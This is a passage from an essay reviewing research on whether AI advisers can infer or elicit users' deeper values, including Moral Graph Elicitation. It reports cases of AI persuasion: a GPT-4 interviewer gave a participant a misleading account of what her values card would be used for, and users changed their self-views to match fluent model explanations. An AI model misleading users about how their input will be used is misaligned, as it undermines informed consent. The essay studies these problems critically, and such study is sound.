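L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people can't fully judge what some life-changing experiences would be like for them by imagining them beforehand. Becoming a parent, for example, can teach someone what it is like to have this child and also change what they care about most. A prospective parent can ask other parents and learn how many of them are glad, but can't tell from this whether they would be glad themselves. Paul suggests that people may have to decide partly based on whether they want to discover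 who they would become.

Waiting to see which choice the user later endorses doesn't always help either. If the user moves, they may make friends and come to love the new city, but if they stay, they may be equally glad they did. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the reverse case, a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Later endorsement doesn't show which choice is better in either case, because the person would endorse whichever choice they made in the first and regret whichever they made in the second.

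### Which self should an adviser serve?

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) treats these questions as a design problem for AI advisers that learn a particular user's values. Lang imagines an adviser that models both the user as they are and the person they want to be, and gives advice that brings the two closer together. What he calls the anchoring problem is how the adviser should respond when the user rejects its picture of who they want to be. The adviser may miss a real change if it keeps to the values the user started with, but it may help the user excuse a lapse if it accepts every revision.

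His example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host has offered them a meat dish. When the adviser mentions their wish to return to vegetarianism, the user says that this isn't who they want to be. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may have changed their mind, or the user may still hold the value and be denying it because they want the meal. "I never cared about that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer care about that" suggests a change of mind, but a person making excuses could say either.

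Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser asks what has changed, and both have to explain themselves. It asks for more explanation of a sudden, large change than of a small, gradual one. A feeling of self-betrayal counts as some evidence of a lapse, though Lang recognises that it can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he is right to help him.

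This is better than silently updating a profile, because the user can correct the adviser. But in practice it favours the user's older values, because Lang wants the adviser to leave its models unchanged for the time being when the evidence is unclear. The user also has to persuade a machine that they have changed, and people who are tired or inarticulate may find this hard even when the change is genuine. Lang also acknowledges the danger that users may accept a false claim about themselves because they think the AI knows better, and then change to fit it. His paper is a philosophical proposal and doesn't test whether an adviser could tell a lapse from a change in values.

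### Agreement now or judgment later

Economists have met a similar problem in deciding when advice makes people better off. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that AI should help people make the choice they would make on their most considered judgment. They take the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgments. If D is what a person chooses and D\* is what they would choose after careful thought, with all the information they could feasibly have had at the time, their error is

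ε = D − D\*.

For retirement saving, D might be the share of pay someone saves. A policy that nudges everyone to save more assumes that ε is negative for everyone. But someone who saves more by visiting their ageing parents less may be worse off. Ludwig and colleagues want advice that allows for such differences. They cite an early savings programme in which workers discussed their goals with a consultant. Of these workers, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

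Their definition uses only the information available when the person made the decision, so new events or a later change in preferences don't show that the decision was wrong. To find out whether someone has reached D\*, they suggest showing a small random sample of users other suggestions and framings and checking whether their choices change. They call this test imperfect. In the earlier cases, it would correctly flag the user whose decision depends on the order of two arguments, but the man recruited by the political group might pass easily because he has learned to dismiss anything that could change his mind.

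Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, written for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), objects to excluding later judgment by definition. A seventy-year-old may realise that a choice that once passed every test of reflection has not survived experience. Nagaraj asks whether the original endorsement or the later reappraisal should count. He also argues that the way people reach a decision matters as well as the decision itself, because they tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when the decision feels like their own. An AI that does the reflecting for them could weaken that feeling and tilt the result towards whatever it treats as important.

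Nagaraj tested the proposal in a small simulation with two AI agents choosing between a practical car and a luxury one. He had biased one agent towards luxury, and a prompt to reflect on its own values corrected it, while a general nudge did not. But he had built the right answer into the simulation, so it can't help decide whether present or later judgment should define the right answer.

Ludwig and colleagues are right that hindsight can be unfair to a decision, and Nagaraj is right that it can reveal something the person should have noticed. Taylor's test can distinguish these cases by what the later judgment corrects. If the user takes the job and the employer unexpectedly closes a year later, their regret doesn't show that they reflected badly. If they instead say, "I knew my partner wanted to stay, and I never asked why", they have identified an omission they could have corrected before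 signing the contract.

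## Can a model infer unstated values from what people do and say?

An assistant has to answer the user with the job offer long before the user can look back on the decision. To act on a deeper value, the assistant must ask about it or infer it from what the user has already done and said. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this inference problem since about 2000, mostly using behaviour alone. One of their results shows that observing a person's behaviour, however much of it, is not enough to infer their values.

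### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns by trial and error to get a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. If a commuter takes the slow road by the river every morning when the motorway is ten minutes faster, the program might infer a reward function that gives the view a higher number than saving ten minutes.

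To get from actions to rewards, the program needs an assumption about how people pursue what they want. The simplest is that they always choose the best option. Since nobody does, researchers often assume instead that people choose better options more often and worse ones by accident. In the usual version, the chance that someone takes a job is

P(take) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is how much more taking the job is worth to them than declining it. If d is 2, they take it about 88% of the time. The program runs this backwards, so that someone who accepts 88 out of 100 such offers gets a d of about 2.

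This works if people's mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over many choices. But many mistakes follow a pattern. Someone might agree to whatever their boss proposes and regret it every time. The formula would treat each agreement as evidence that they like the proposals, so more data would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

### Three explanations of one acceptance

Suppose the user takes the job. Each of these accounts explains why:

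- The user values their career and chooses well.
- The user values the relationship but gives in to pressure from relatives who are impressed by the salary.
- The user wants their career to fail, and reliably picks whichever option serves their aims worst.

The last account is absurd, but it fits the choice. Suppose accepting is worth +1 and declining is worth −1 to someone who values their career. If they pick the option with the higher value, they accept. Someone with the opposite values, for whom accepting is worth −1 and declining is worth +1, also accepts if they pick the option with the lower value, because the two reversals cancel out.

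More observation looks like the obvious remedy. If the user turned down a well-paid job last year, when no relatives were pressing them, the account based on pressure becomes more plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this remedy can't settle the matter. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

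p(R) = π.

Even if an observer had complete knowledge of the policy π, which no real observer could have, every reward function R would fit the behaviour when combined with some planner. This is because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless.

In the user's case, someone who favours the career account can explain last year's refusal as a miscalculation. Someone who favours the pressure account can explain any new acceptance as the result of pressure the user now puts on themselves. The reversed account never needs adjusting, because it makes the same prediction as the career account in every situation.

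An adviser that assumes nothing about the user's rationality can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Using a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the adviser does, some reward function that fits everything the user has done makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this preference does little to rule out the reversed account, even though that account seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. The program for the reversed account is barely longer than the one for the ordinary account because it adds only two minus signs.

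Some of the simplest accounts of what a user wants are useless. In one, the user wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the user always wants to do exactly what they are doing, and does it perfectly. Both require a description of the user's behaviour and almost nothing else. A sensible account also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. It might have to include how far relatives can sway the user, and whether they sway the user more about money than about holidays. This detail makes it longer, so a preference for short accounts favours the useless ones.

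This part of the argument is less certain than the proof about planners. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in one letter. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible accounts are longer, and part of their support is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe. The point about the reversed account is firmer, and it matters more for advice because an adviser who believed that account would recommend the opposite of what the user wants.

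The career account and the pressure account may predict the same behaviour, but they lead to different advice. A friend who believed the career account would help with the salary, while one who believed the pressure account would ask about the relatives. In physics, a tie like this would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that if two theories will always make the same predictions, people can use either one.

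### The assumptions people use

Nobody takes the reversed account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. For example, the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed account.

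Another assumption is that people usually mean what they say about themselves. Speech is a kind of behaviour, so it also has to be interpreted. A user might tell the assistant that the relationship comes first because it is true, or because it sounds better than admitting that they want the money. The assistant can treat the statement as evidence of what the user values only if it assumes that people are mostly sincere and know what they value. That is a fair assumption in general, but the search for deeper values is about the exceptions, where what people say they want differs from what they care about.

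What people say can still be very informative, especially when it reveals how they reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, having judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to match the bet. You could tell which one she had if you could follow her reasoning and understood what each step referred to. Users can supply some of these steps. The statement "I'm asking about salary because my mother keeps bringing it up" helps more to separate the career account from the pressure account than ten years of payslips would.

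### Does a language model know enough about people?

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) argues that language models may have picked up the normative assumptions from the vast amounts of text they learn from, in which people explain themselves and each other. In its example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause, but a language model that has to explain the choice in words gives sensible reasons.

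Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model compare many pairs of options and list reasons for choosing each one, then condense the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. They used these dimensions to restrict what a statistical model could conclude from a person's choices. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The restricted model predicted further choices better than one restricted to random dimensions, and participants' corrections could improve the predictions again.

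So a language model's knowledge of people does supply useful assumptions about the reasons people commonly have. Those assumptions are enough when the rival explanation is alphabetical order. The job offer is harder because ambition, debt, boredom and pressure from relatives are all common reasons for taking a job. With general knowledge, the assistant can list these reasons but has little help in deciding which one applies to this user. The experiments can't show that the model found the right reasons either, because they scored predictions of choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that accounts with quite different values can predict the same choices.

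Assumptions about what counts as a mistake also partly reflect the person making them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. When a grown son moves home to look after his father, one observer may think he has given in to pressure, and another that he is doing what matters most to him. A language model that leans towards one of these views got it from its training text or the company that trained it.

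There is some evidence that language models favor certain values. In *Whose Values?* (2025), language models rewrote constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic discussion threads, and human readers judged which values the comments expressed. The rewritten versions expressed conservative values less, and benevolence and concern for all people more. A model asked to report what a writer values might alter those values in a similar way, even though many readers will think the changes improved the comments.

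### The Schwartz questionnaire

To check whether a model has inferred someone's values correctly, researchers need a measure of those values. Most use the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide a person's life and that matter more to some people than to others. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone in a sentence, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", and asks respondents how much that person is like them, rather than asking them to rate "tradition" or "power" directly. An older version, described in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), uses 40 descriptions to measure ten values, and the revised version uses 57 to measure 19.

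*Value Portrait* (2025) relies on self-report because behaviour would be a poor measure of values. People don't always act on their values and often do what others expect of them. The paper adds that asking about resemblance makes people less likely to give the answer that looks best. It also accepts that some people don't know their own values well, which a questionnaire can't correct for.

### A month of conversation

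*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), the study behind the value charts mentioned earlier, tested whether a model could fill in the 57-item questionnaire for people after reading their casual conversations. Its 20 participants were aged 20 to 29, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and reported 15 cultural identities between them.

Participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a human friend. They each sent it an average of 159 messages over a mean of 24 days, about work, friends, food and games. Yun and colleagues wanted values to emerge without prompting, so Day's basic instructions didn't mention them. But before each session, another model planned how Day should approach the participant, and one version of the planning model's instructions told it to look for "core motivations, fears, values".

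Participants also answered the questionnaire themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, then read each person's chats and answered all 57 items as that person. On the six-point scale, its answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the model's and participants' rankings of values was about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

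These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing would give the exact answer 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the participant's answers. The model clearly did better than that. A harder baseline would be guesses from someone who knows what people are generally like but has never met the participant. Most people say they care about their friends, for example, so always guessing "like me" on those items would often come close. Yun and colleagues didn't set out to measure raw accuracy, and they report no baseline of this kind.

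They do report weighted kappa, a measure of how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Some of the 19 values came out like this:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
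| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction in thought, the model came within one point of a person's answer three times out of four, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone in the group rated independent thinking highly, so the model could be close to everyone's answer without telling people apart. For humility, its answers were further off, but it was better at telling people apart. An assistant needs to do this to identify a particular user's values, and the average kappa across all 19 values was only about 0.25.

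### What the model got wrong

Gemini tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this came from its training data. If they are right, the model's inferences relied on a normative assumption that people want independence. A sample of 20 young people, many of them starting degrees or careers, can't show how widespread the problem is. But the same tendency could affect the user with the job offer. An assistant that overestimates how much the user values independence may treat the partner's wish to stay as an obstacle to what the user wants, when it could be part of what the user cares about.

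Many of the errors came from what participants hadn't mentioned. One had never talked about national security, so the model inferred that he didn't value it and scored him 2, where he had scored himself 5. Another had given himself 6 for caring about nature, and the model gave him 2. The model also sometimes gave too much weight to a detail. It scored one participant 2 for valuing wealth, where he had given himself 5, partly on the evidence that he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch.

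The model was sometimes confident but wrong about what a remark meant. One woman wrote that she exists "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed by others, with 95% confidence. She had given herself 3, and explained that she doesn't much care what people think of her. The model had misread a remark about how she sees herself as one about her reputation.

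Letting a model decline to answer is one way to reduce errors about values a person never mentions. In *Value Faces* (2026), models rate people's values from their conversations and have a separate code for values that never came up. Different models' ratings usually fall within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This shows the method is consistent, but models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake about a person.

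When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 chose the one based on their own answers and five chose the model's. They also rated replies that a model had written in their voice. Replies based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5 out of 6 for resemblance, but those based on random values averaged between 3.3 and 3.7. Several participants found the replies based on random values pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

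The 13 participants who left convinced that AI can understand human values had therefore seen a chart that most of the group thought was worse than their own. People seem to have been impressed by the model's reasoning, which linked remarks they had forgotten making. The man with no comments on national security read the model's explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been persuaded by a fluent argument to give up a value he held. Yun and colleagues think he deferred too readily to a machine.

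The study's best candidate for a deeper value comes from the same man. A PhD student, he said the model had picked up a wish to be rich, which "kind of leaks through in my chat" despite what he told himself. The model may have discovered a real value, but his agreement is weak evidence because he is also the participant who most clearly changed his view of himself to match an explanation.

### Larger studies of survey answers

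Other researchers build "digital twins", models that answer new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises two large projects. Because people don't always answer consistently, both projects divide the model's accuracy by how often participants repeated their own answers when asked again. If a person gives the same answers 80% of the time and the model matches 60% of their answers, its adjusted score is 0.75.

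One project built its models from interviews. The models' adjusted score was 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 0.86 when they were also given survey data. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interviews helped, but most of the score was achievable without them. On economic games, where people make decisions about money, the adjusted score was 0.66.

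The other project, Twin-2K-500, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds. Even with hundreds of earlier answers from each person, its models matched only about 72% of answers (0.88 after the adjustment).

Inferred values can be checked without relying on self-report. *Whose Values?* describes a project that inferred value profiles for 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. The difference between two users' profiles was related to how much they disagreed with each other. This suggests that the profiles captured something real about users' values, although people who talk about different subjects might also get different profiles.

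### Today's answer and next month's

Nearly all of these studies score a model on whether it matches the answer a person gives or the choice they make now. Klingefjord and colleagues' proposal needs a model to identify values that a person hasn't stated but would agree with. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose a user rates wealth 5 out of 6 today, but would rate it 2 after a month of thinking about why they want it. A model that predicts 5 gets full marks, while a model that predicts 2 is scored as three points off. Under a test based on self-report, identifying a deeper value therefore counts as an error whenever that value conflicts with what the person says.

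The adjustment for consistency has the same limitation, because it treats any change in a person's answers over two weeks as noise. Most of the change probably is noise, but some participants may have changed an answer because they had thought about the question.

General value scores also leave out the situation. The user with the job offer might score 5 for achievement and 5 for caring about the people close to them. A model could predict both scores perfectly and still fail to identify which value should decide this move, or whether the user wants the money for a home for the two of them.

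*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) comes closest to testing reflective judgment. Of its 30 participants, 21 judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game was behaving respectfully, and nine decided what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. Each participant first discussed some examples with a system running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which suggested features they might be relying on and others to consider. They then judged 50 new scenarios. A model given this discussion predicted their judgments 9% to 12% more accurately than one given examples and explanations but no reflective discussion.

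This shows that a record of someone's reflection helps a model predict what they will decide straight afterwards. An assistant advising the user would need to predict this before the user reflects, without such a record. Participants also made their judgments soon after talking to the system that was learning from them, so some may have adopted its suggestions. We can also learn little about what they would want from their own lives from their views on respect in an apple orchard.

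*Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the right target in theory. It defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which people, judging by their later preferences, support how things went and would not rather have had an available alternative. It leaves open how to elicit or infer this. No study published since the start of 2025 appears to have tested directly whether a model can predict which values people will endorse after reflection. Such a study would need to check whether the model predicts those values better than each person's own first answer does. If the first answer is the better predictor, the assistant has no good reason to put its own view of the user's values first.

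## Can a conversation with an AI bring out deeper values?

If an assistant can't reliably infer what a user values, it can ask. In a conversation, the user can correct a wrong guess, remember how they made an earlier decision, or put into words something they had only half noticed. But part of the user's answer may come from the questions themselves, as seems to have happened with the people who compared cleaner air with a computer.

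The 2024 paper in which Klingefjord and colleagues make the claim about deeper values also presents an interview designed to bring them out. The interview is one stage of a process called Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews many people and condenses each person's answers into a description of a value. Participants then judge which values are wiser, and their votes produce a map that developers could use to train a model.

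### What the interviewer looks for

Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policies" for the things a person attends to when making a choice. A policy is "constitutive" if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

Defined like this, a value is harder to pick up from a speech, because you need to have lived by it to know what you look for. It is also harder to state. When someone asks people about their values, most of them reply with goals, rules or slogans, so the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, has four kinds of question for getting further. With the user who has the job offer, they might go like this:

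- Similar choices: "When the two of you have made a big decision before, what did you pay attention to?"
- The good behind a rule: if the user says that nobody should turn down a raise, "What does that rule protect?"
- The user's own history: "Have you ever given up money for something? What were you looking at then?"
- Role models: "Do you know anyone who handled a move like this well? What would they pay attention to?"

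All four ask what a person notices, which is a good way to avoid one of the earlier problems. The user may never have ranked the relationship against financial security, but they can probably remember what they were thinking about when the couple last moved. They may remember those thoughts as nobler than they were, and the chatbot can't check.

Once the chatbot has some policies, it checks that they are more than means to an end. A second prompt turns them into a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes until they are satisfied. For the user with the job offer, a good card might be titled "Deciding Together" and list moments when one partner goes quiet, or chances for each to say what they would miss.

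### From a slogan to a card

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT and discussed what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. One was from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, one was about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used, and one was from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.

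One woman began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological opening messages were, and hers got the highest rating of any on the abortion question.

The chatbot asked for a personal story, but she cited a commandment instead. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself, but that she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. When the chatbot asked what stood out, she said that she had been scared and worried and hadn't fully considered the outcome, and that she now thinks about how others would feel. After a further question, she returned to the Bible as the place to look for guidance.

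The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence". It instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs and to attend to feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, the consequences of not adhering, and situations where the beliefs guide users' decisions.

In about six questions, the interview succeeded in getting from a slogan to an experience that the woman might not have mentioned otherwise. But the card mostly restates her opening position in milder words and leaves out the most useful part of what she said. She had been in nearly the same position as the girl, and she remembered being frightened and not thinking it through. An assistant that had learned this could ask the girl how frightened she is and whether she has had time to consider what each choice would mean.

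She also approved the card only for users who were Christian because, she said, encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She still refused. It then asked her to consider only ChatGPT's interactions with her, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the card in the paper doesn't include her condition.

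The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. The first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), describes the aim as a single model that people of every ideology and culture could consider wise. (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman belong to this institute.) The woman therefore accepted her card after hearing an inaccurate account of its purpose, so her acceptance is a poor basis for counting the card as hers.

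### Stories, votes and a ranking

Cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow when several apply. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to choose the wiser value, and they considered one value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. They didn't want to choose by popularity because people's values improve as they learn, so many people may later outgrow a popular value.

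Few people could apply that definition without help, so GPT-4 writes a story for each possible change from one value to another. It first names something meaningful that both values are really about. It then explains what the person has understood about the first value, and how each item on the old card changes in light of the new one.

The link between discipline and curiosity in the earlier homework question is based on a story of this kind, and GPT-4 supplied the shared purpose. In the story, the narrator relies on routines and role models but often feels exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spends hours researching it and concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting way to grow.

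Each participant read three stories and voted on whether the person in each had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. Where voters broadly agreed, the researchers linked the first card to the second for a particular context, in this case "when motivation is an issue". The cards and links make up the moral graph.

To rank the cards, they used PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. A card gets a higher score if voters judge it wiser than other cards that score well. In the standard version,

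score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / n(u),

where the sum covers every card u with a link to v, and n(u) is the number of links leading out of u. Suppose voters link discipline to curiosity, and curiosity to a third card. Discipline scores 0.15, curiosity about 0.28 and the third card about 0.39. Curiosity and the third card have one incoming link each, but the third comes top because it also gains from the votes for curiosity.

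Klingefjord and colleagues compare their method to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the referrals. The method assumes that if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. They think this holds for at least one step but say it needs more research.

The ranking is meant to let people with relevant experience influence the result without anyone choosing experts beforehand. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers added links from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

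This is encouraging for the idea that an assistant could pass on to a user what other people have learned. For example, someone deciding whether to move for work might well benefit from the values of people who have done it. But the evidence comes from one card on one question, and most of the conversations with experienced participants led to other cards.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 75.2% had gained respect for other participants, and 70.3% had learned something about other people's values. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. People who opened with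 slogans were as likely as other participants to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues had two other samples of 300 Americans use Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short comments. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every question they compared. The interview may be the better method, but people may also have rated it better because they enjoyed talking to a chatbot that seemed interested in them.

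These figures show that the interview is practical and that people like it. A different question bears most directly on deeper values. Participants saw their own card next to two neighbouring cards, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same result as 89% endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. The question about fairness doesn't support this much stronger claim, because people can consider a result fair and still prefer their own value. If the claim were right, most participants would have judged a value they hadn't stated to be better than one they had, which is close to what the proposal needs.

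The woman's card ended up in a religious part of the graph, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT would consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Someone who thinks abortion is murder might accept that this card won fairly without agreeing that it is wiser than their own. The paper doesn't report whether the woman thought the card was wiser or only that it won fairly.

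People in the trial also considered how ChatGPT should answer someone else, so the trial doesn't show whether the interview would change how the user with the job offer sees their own situation.

### A gain in wisdom or a good story?

Participants voted on stories about fictional people, which GPT-4 had written to make each change in values look like an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories this way so that voters would judge a particular kind of improvement and not just pick a favourite value. But they wrote GPT-4's instructions on the assumption that the two values share a purpose, and a capable language model can find one for almost any pair.

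The astronomy story also doesn't match the parent's question, which was what to do about a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer. The story is about someone exploring their own hobby, which is easy to approve of but is little help in deciding how to handle a child's homework. A voter could sincerely agree that the narrator had become wiser and still think the boy needs a timetable.

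One can also easily write an equally attractive story in the other direction. In it, the narrator used to follow every new interest and had a cupboard full of abandoned hobbies. A neighbour persuades them to practise the piano for twenty minutes each morning, and by spring they can play a whole piece. They realise that an interest needs discipline to grow. If most voters would call this narrator wiser too, their votes depend more on the quality of the stories than on the relation between the values.

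In the first analysis, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two because voters disagreed about the direction. This would be strong evidence of consensus if voters had read equally persuasive stories in both directions for each pair. Neither account of the trial reports how often they did.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model could bias the method and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of people changing their values instead. This would help, but Taylor's test of a step would still apply, since a sincere convert can describe a loss as a gain.

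The 2023 report expresses the hope that a more capable future AI could add new values to the graph for people to check. It sets the condition that the AI must be unable to produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. The trial didn't test whether GPT-4 met this condition.

Participants saw a mixture of cards from all three questions and chose those they thought wise to apply to their own question. They chose cards from the same question 38.2% of the time and cards from a different one 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that values carry over to new situations. The similar rates could also arise because the cards are general. A card about helping someone think for themselves, for example, could suit both a worried parent and a girl considering an abortion.

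But people might also approve of agreeable cards whatever the situation. If a card from the question about rioters' weapons suits the abortion question as well as a card made for it, perhaps participants weren't paying much attention to the question. That would be a problem for a theory in which values depend heavily on context. However, participants rejected more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't approving everything.

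A third explanation for the similar approval rates is how the system chose the cards. It started with 12 cards that had done well in earlier votes and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own card. Participants therefore saw cards that resembled something they had already said, whichever question the cards came from.

The researchers could separate these explanations by showing people some randomly chosen cards and asking them to judge the same cards for two questions. If someone picks the same cards for the weapons question as for the abortion question, they are probably responding to the cards alone. If their choices change but they still favor cards from other questions, the claim that values carry over becomes much stronger.

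The figures for how well the cards represented people are similarly ambiguous. After each interview, the system looked for an existing card with nearly the same meaning and, if it found one, showed the participant that card instead of the new one. Some people were therefore judging words that came from someone else's interview. When asked later, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. We would expect this result if people share values, but also if the cards are as general as the random-value replies in Yun and colleagues' study.

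### The model that followed

When the 2024 paper appeared, Klingefjord and colleagues were already training a model on a new, larger moral graph. In *Wise AI*, an earlier grant proposal, Klingefjord had promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months.

In December 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute presented WiseLLaMa-8B, a version of a small open model from Meta. Its values came from a stronger language model rather than from interviews. For each training question, the stronger model worked out what situation the user was in and what it would be wise to attend to, then wrote a reply based on those considerations. WiseLLaMa-8B therefore isn't evidence of whether the interview brings out anything useful.

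The Meaning Alignment Institute asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate its model's responses to new questions. It reports that the model lectured users less about morality and that participants found its replies more interesting and novel, but calls these findings "by no means conclusive evidence". The model's documentation, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), warns that values learned from synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations, and states that no paper accompanies the model.

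The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't appear to have released a model trained on values from interviews. None of the posts listed in its newsletter, the latest from February 2026, announces one, and its project page describes the larger graph as "synthetic" too. It is therefore still unknown whether users would prefer a model trained on the human graph.

The aim can change when a model supplies the values. In one example from the December 2024 post, a user wants revenge on a former partner. The model might lead her towards personal empowerment, a gesture of repair or a journaling exercise, depending on where her values and the model's overlap, and she "may even be inspired by the model's values". Any of these may well be better for her than revenge, but being inspired by the model's values is different from discovering her own, and the assistant shouldn't describe one as the other.

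### Testing a conversation by prediction

If the interview brings out something real, it should help a model predict what the person decides later. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that can be judged this way, the reflective dialogue whose main result was reported earlier. The system's steps show what the conversation contributed.

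Participants watched a blue character pick apples on a grid with four orchards, one of which belonged to the character. The system had sorted more than a thousand short sequences into groups by similarity, and it showed participants one from each group for variety. Participants explained in a few sentences whether the character was being respectful in each sequence.

The language model then generated suggestions. For example, it might output a guess that the participant wanted the character to stay in its own orchard, followed by a question about whether picking up garbage or taking other people's apples also mattered. The participant could disagree or explain the first sequences again.

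Finally, the system asked about the sequence it found hardest to classify. If p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q the probability it gives to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|.

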